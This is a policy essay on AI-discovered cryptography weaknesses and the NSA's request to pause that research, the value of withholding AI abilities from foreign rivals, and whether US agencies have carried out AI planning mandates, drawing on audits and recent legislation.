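Mathematical ideas, as well as models, can be dangerous. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. A new shortcut for solving them could break systems that have no software bugs. Engineers couldn't fix the mathematics, so they would have to replace the encryption method everywhere.

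While testing unreleased models in 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of this widely used encryption and told the government. On 2 December the NSA warned of a significant threat and urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption, which relies on different mathematics and was designed to resist quantum computers. The next day The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* says further work was to go to small teams in close contact with the NSA. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's NCSC, who said the discovery was new and valid but there was no immediate danger.

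OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on common encryption. They now plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

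Anthropic and OpenAI didn't announce a pause or mention the NSA's request. They cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the news agency AFP took this to mean that the companies were continuing their tests.

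#### Keeping a finding secret and stopping the research

The NSA asked to limit who knows about an existing weakness and to stop the research. Limiting knowledge of the weakness has few drawbacks and gives defenders time to replace the method. But if the research stops, American officials may not learn about the next weakness until someone uses it against them.

Goldwasser's argument seems right about the research. Two competing companies made such findings separately within months, so a third laboratory with a good enough model might do so too. Foreign mathematicians also now know from the public warning that there is something to find. But the warning was necessary, because few organisations would pay to replace working encryption without being told why.

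The NSA's best reply is that a method cannot be stolen if nobody has discovered it. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026) relays an Axios report that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. That fear is reasonable because the companies may be below level three and one person could memorise a mathematical method. Small teams would reduce the risk even if the research continued. Axios also reported that the laboratories had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. If the attack needs a great deal of computing, limits on chip exports could delay a rival who already knew the method.

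A rule associated with the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps estimate how much such a delay matters. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until an enemy can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some secrets will come out too early, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose diplomatic cables must stay secret for ten years and their network needs two years to replace its encryption. The last cable sent under the old method is safe only if the enemy needs at least twelve years to break it, so a six-month delay hardly matters. For a bank's login system, x is almost zero because a forged login is useful only while the bank still accepts the old method, so a six-month delay could prevent many thefts.

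There is also less reason to keep an attack secret if people don't yet rely on the method it breaks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and another on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted the next day by Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new methods and those that survive such attacks deserve more trust. His argument fails only if AI also breaks the replacements.

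There is also some reason to be wary when the NSA decides what researchers may study, because the agency both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. It once promoted a flawed random number generator that became part of a federal standard. NIST stopped recommending the generator in 2014, after leaked documents had confirmed suspicions about it. In December 2026 the NSA acted better than that history might suggest when it told everyone to abandon the weak methods. But outsiders still can't check whether a pause would mainly protect the public or the agency's own advantage.

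### What a few months are worth

Supporters of keeping powerful models and findings from foreign rivals rarely promise permanent secrecy. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that an August 2026 industry letter, signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and others, described a "defenders' window" in which AI could help people fix weaknesses that had built up for years. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead over China to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen the American position in negotiations.

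Mahmood (2026), who directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, adds that China is short of capital, talent and chips, and so must increasingly compete by illegitimate means. If that is right, better security and a crackdown on distillation should slow its laboratories considerably. 2027 may be a good test of this claim if the pressure of November continues.

The harm from denying access depends on what officials deny and to whom. Guarding model weights slows a company's research but doesn't affect its customers. Removing a model from the market does far more harm. Rasser (2026) called for the government to have a milder option in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, written after the June shutdown of Mythos and Fable. The Commerce Department's letter applied to both a British bank's security staff and a Russian spy. An ally that loses a tool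 overnight has good reason to choose a supplier that Washington can't shut off, and some of those suppliers are Chinese.

Neither side has measured how long Americans delay rivals by withholding an ability. CAISI and the British institute could find out by keeping a fixed list of dangerous abilities. They would record when an American model first had each ability, when the public could first use such a model, and when a foreign model first matched it. If rivals took three months to match abilities that American companies had released and nine to match those they had withheld, withholding would have delayed them by six months. The testers would need to compare many abilities, because companies tend to withhold the hardest ones, which rivals would be slow to match anyway. They would also miss any model that a foreign state kept secret.

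The other half of the measurement is how much defenders repair in the extra time. If hospitals fix 5 percent of their remaining flaws each month, they would fix about 14 percent in three extra months, which would hardly justify cutting off allies. At 25 percent a month, they would fix about 58 percent. For the cryptography findings, the equivalent figure is the share of important systems that move to the new encryption each month. The NSA could start by publishing that figure for the government's own unclassified networks.

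## Whether agencies carry out the plans they are ordered to make

A plan to guard models or warn hospitals is useful only if the agency told to write it does so reasonably on time. So far, agencies have usually appointed the officials and adopted the internal policies required of them, but they have often been late with reports to Congress and even later with work that several agencies must do together. Most of this evidence comes from audits of agencies' own use of AI, which auditors have examined much more closely than planning against foreign misuse.

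### The deepfake reports

In December 2019, Congress ordered the DNI to report on foreign deepfakes by mid-June 2020. Congress wanted an unclassified document, according to WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), so the public had some chance of seeing it. Rob Miller asked the DNI's office for a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, along with any later updates and notifications. The office's answer was due on 9 January 2023, and Miller was still waiting in May 2024.

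The Director of National Intelligence may have sent the report to the intelligence committees without anyone publishing it, so the lack of a public version doesn't show that the director disobeyed. But nobody outside the government can tell whether the report was delivered privately or never delivered.

Congress also seems to have dropped the part of the order that required updates. Miller's request cites subsection (d) for that requirement, but in the current law that subsection contains only definitions. Counsel Stack's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications* lists an amendment from the defense act for fiscal year 2023. If that amendment removed the requirement, it lasted three years.

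A similar order had a more visible result. In the next year's defense act, Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to report on forged digital content every year for five years (AGORA, *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title XC, Section 9004*, 2021). The department released a report on the subject in January 2025 (Edwards, *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, 2025).

### Biden's order and memorandum

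Agencies responded quickly to at least part of Biden's executive order of October 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked 13 of the order's requirements that were due by the end of March 2024 and reported in *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) that agencies had acted on them.

The requirements GAO selected covered management and hiring, and were among the easier ones to meet. The Justice Department met one in February 2024 by announcing a chief AI officer. The result is weak evidence of whether agencies carried out the order's harder security provisions. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended any remaining duties.

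The 2024 memorandum is harder to judge because almost all the work it required fell to the Trump administration, which had not asked for it. Even the 90-day review of intelligence priorities was due two days into Trump's term, and all the main testing deadlines came later.

Some of the work Biden wanted evidently continued, since CAISI has tested unreleased models. But the number of evaluations it has announced doesn't show whether it tested its first two models by the deadline of 22 April 2025.

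Trump's own memorandum of June 2026 also set deadlines that have now passed. By 3 September, the Defense Department had to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and officials had to issue a classified annex and a policy for governing AI in national security systems (White House). An earlier defense act requires the department to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the weapons directive (Basumallik and colleagues).

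### What the auditors found

The clearest evidence comes from audits that Congress ordered in December 2022, when it gave the intelligence agencies a long list of AI tasks and told their inspectors general to check progress within two years. The Energy Department's inspector general published *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy’s Integration* (2024). The Justice Department's inspector general published *Audit of the DEA’s and FBI’s Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

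| Office | Requirements checked | Met | Waiting for the DNI | Unfinished for other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department intelligence office | 13 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| FBI | 15 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| DEA intelligence office | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 |

All three offices missed the 21 June 2023 deadline for a report to Congress on their use of AI. Fifteen months later, neither the FBI nor the DEA had sent one. The report was supposed to list any money or legal powers an agency needed to move faster, so the delay also kept Congress from learning how to help.

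The larger delay was at the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), which was supposed to give agencies two things by June 2023, a procedure for approving contractors' computer systems and guidance on choosing new technology projects. The auditors expected the guidance in 2025. After the auditors had finished their main work, a Department of Energy official told them that the DNI had begun to circulate a draft AI policy.

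These tasks concerned the agencies' own use of AI, so the delays are evidence of how agencies treat orders, not of how well they track foreign threats. The Energy Department's intelligence office was already analysing AI development around the world, although the 2022 law did not require it to.

#### Defense and homeland security

GAO examined the Defense Department's AI planning in *DOD Should Improve Strategies, Inventory Process, and Collaboration Guidance* (2022). The department had nine AI strategies and related plans, but none of them fully described the resources required or the risks of adopting AI. GAO made seven recommendations, and the department has since carried out six. Its new AI strategy of November 2023 addressed several of them, including one about the lack of measures for judging progress.

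The seventh asked the department to define who is responsible for what when its parts work together on AI. Officials expected to finish soon after October 2024. They issued a charter for the chief AI office that November but not the directive that was to follow it, then reorganised the office in August 2025. They now expect to finish in April 2027, five years after GAO asked. FEDweek, a newsletter for federal employees, reported that another GAO review also found that the department had not made anyone responsible for defining its AI workforce.

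The department is slow on other subjects as well. According to *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO considered 79 of its recommendations to the department most urgent in May 2025. In about a year, the department carried out 17 of them, and GAO took another 16 off the priority list. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Report* says the DNI's office had 44 unresolved recommendations dating back as far as 2011, many of them about matters such as staff and buildings.

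There is less evidence about Homeland Security. GAO has recommended that Homeland Security, Defense and two other agencies require their staff to collect lessons from buying AI systems, and all four agreed. In an earlier review of 23 civilian agencies, published in December 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies because they had not fully met federal AI requirements.

### The committee on adversaries' future AI

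The Defense Department's steering committee on future AI, which section 1535 required it to set up by 1 April 2026, is the most important current test of whether agencies carry out planning mandates. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. No clearer evidence seems to have emerged since. The department may still have complied without saying so, because Congress didn't require it to announce either step.

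Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to get the committee to act before the deadline. On 3 March, he wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that DeepSeek had caught "much of our national security community by surprise" and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter.

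The senator's questions are more precise than the law. He asked how well the department could predict the abilities of Chinese models before their release, and what information would improve its estimate of the gap between them and American models. He also asked whether it could detect a secret Chinese data centre, which signs it should watch for (such as power, cooling and chip deliveries), and how China might hide those signs. A report that answered these questions would be a real warning plan, but a letter from one senator doesn't oblige the committee to answer them.

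Even if the committee exists, meeting every three months would allow it only three or four meetings before its report is due on 31 January 2027. It has no dedicated staff or budget, although the department's 2026 budget plan set aside $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to Axios. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its senior members will pass the work to junior staff, who could write an acceptable report but would lack the authority to settle disputes between the armed services.

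Whether the NSA has written its security guidance under section 6601 is even harder to judge, because the law sets no deadline and allows a classified version (AGORA). An outsider who can't find the guidance can't tell whether the NSA is still writing it or has sent it only to selected companies.

### Three plans compared

GAO looks for six features in a national strategy. The strategy should explain its purpose and how it was prepared, define the problem, set goals with ways to measure progress, identify the resources required, assign roles, and fit with other plans. The table scores section 1535, Trump's Memorandum 11, and the charter of the Super Intelligence Force on these features. All three are partly orders to plan, so each also gets credit for a feature that it requires officials to supply later. The scores are judgments, and those for the charter are based on press accounts.

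| Feature | Section 1535 | Memorandum 11 | Force's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and method | Partly: clear duties, no method | Partly: clear purpose, no method | Partly: clear purpose, no known method |
| Definition of the problem | Partly: covers adversaries' AI, but AGI is undefined | Partly: names foreign AI and distillation, but ranks no threats | Partly: lists many risks, with little on foreign AI projects |
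| Goals and measures | Partly: measurable goals for the department's own spending | Partly: dated tasks, no measures of success | No: a dated report, no known measures |
| Resources | Partly: must estimate needs, but has no budget | Partly: covers computing and hiring, but provides no money | No: none reported |
| Roles | Yes: members and leaders named by office | Partly: several officials often share a task | Partly: leaders named, powers unclear |
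| Links to other plans | No | Yes: connects to existing AI, weapons and science policies | Partly: reviews existing powers and reporting systems |

Section 1535 is strongest on roles and Memorandum 11 on links to other plans, so each could serve as a model for the other. None of the three includes a measure of whether foreign misuse has become harder. The NSA's partnerships with companies, for example, could have a target for the number of hours between the agency identifying a foreign spy's false account and the company closing it.

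The charter looks weakest, but at least one of its ideas is important. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a duty would go well beyond the voluntary September accord and could give legal force to the early-warning system that Emil Michael is to build.

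The administration can also extend the group's work past the 120-day deadline or transfer it to an agency, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The group reports its findings to Trump and his chief of staff, so Congress has no right to them under the charter as reported. Representative Trahan complained that the group lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Senator Warner said that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role carried, or whether it included reviewing the most advanced models (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*).

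A high score for a plan would not guarantee that the agency carries it out. The Defense Department improved its written AI strategy in 2023, but its officials are still working out who is responsible for what.

### Orders that changed what agencies did

Planning mandates have had some effect. The Energy Department's intelligence office appointed a chief AI officer in February 2024, as the 2022 law required. The FBI began drafting an AI policy the month after that law passed and published it in October 2024. It also started its first full inventory of its AI systems, including those used for national security, partly because federal law required one.

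In February 2024, the DNI also carried out one useful part of the 2022 law by letting the heads of intelligence agencies use more flexible contracts, worth up to $75 million each, for research and prototypes. By September, the FBI had still not passed this power down to its purchasing officials (Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General).

An agency can appoint an officer or write an internal policy by itself with few resources. Analyzing foreign AI requires intelligence from several agencies, and issuing a warning may also require a company's cooperation. So the good results on management tasks are only weak evidence that agencies will do well on the harder plans that matter most for foreign misuse.

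### Why agencies fall behind

Agencies often blame a shortage of money and skilled staff. The FBI told auditors that it paid less than private companies and some other agencies, that many good candidates failed background checks, and that it had no research budget for testing new tools. These problems explain slow adoption of AI better than a missing report, which should not take many engineers to write. The large staff cuts at the DNI's office began in 2025, so they can't explain the deadlines missed in 2023, but they may well cause new delays.

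Waiting for other offices probably did more harm. Supporters of mandates recommend naming a responsible official, and the DNI was that official for most of the 2022 tasks. When the DNI's office fell behind, up to 11 of an agency's 13 tasks stopped. The DEA also wanted its AI policy to follow Biden's national security memorandum, so it could not settle the details until the White House finished the memorandum, which Trump has since rescinded.

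Unclear wording adds to the delay. The 2022 law called for an office to help companies sell to the intelligence agencies, and Energy Department officials were waiting to learn whether they had to open their own. Section 1535's use of the term "AGI" is similarly unclear.

Sometimes an agency's leaders do not share the priorities of the plans they are ordered to make. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Another section of the 2026 defense act requires the Defense Department to write security standards for AI contractors and to weigh the standards' benefits against how much they would slow development. Basumallik and colleagues expect that Congress will have to press the department to take security seriously.

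By September 2025, GAO had identified 94 AI-related requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance. Officials with that many requirements to meet will tend to prioritize the ones that someone checks on.

### What might help

The easiest remedy is to require regular briefings. Section 1533 of the 2026 defense act is a good model. It creates a team to assess the Defense Department's AI systems and requires the department to brief the defense committees within 30 days of each main milestone, beginning with the team's creation. If Congress had put the same rule in section 1535, members would have known by May whether the steering committee existed.

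Section 1533 also shows that a deadline can be set too late. The team has until June 2027 to finish its method for assessing models and until January 2028 to assess the department's major systems. By then, the department will probably have replaced many of the models it uses now. Briefings would help only if members of Congress used them to ask for earlier results.

Congress can also add requirements gradually. On autonomous weapons, it first ordered briefings on policy changes, then annual reports on approvals and deployments. The 2026 act added a notice whenever the department waives its rules. Each new requirement filled a gap in the previous one. The same approach could work for section 6601, starting with a deadline for the NSA to tell the intelligence committees what it has issued and to whom.

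A more forceful option is to tie money to delivery. Congress could withhold part of an office's administrative budget until a report arrives, and the Senate's 2027 defense bill already contains limits on officials' travel for similar purposes. Such penalties work best when an official has neglected a task. If the office is short of analysts, cutting its budget will delay the report further, so limiting the leader's travel is usually better than cutting staff.

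Naming a responsible official works only if others can proceed when that official is late. A law could let each agency use its own interim policy whenever the DNI misses a deadline. The FBI did much the same when it based its AI policy on ethical principles that the DNI's office had published in 2020. For foreign threats, the CIA or the NSA could send Congress its own assessment if a joint one was late, and the DNI could reconcile them afterwards.

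Future mandates should also require audits. The public knows about the missed 2023 deadlines only because Congress ordered inspectors general to look for them, and neither section 1535 nor section 6601 contains such an order. An audit of the steering committee could begin soon after its 31 January report, when the committee will have eleven months left and no further report to write. The auditor could check whether anyone in the department was acting on the report.
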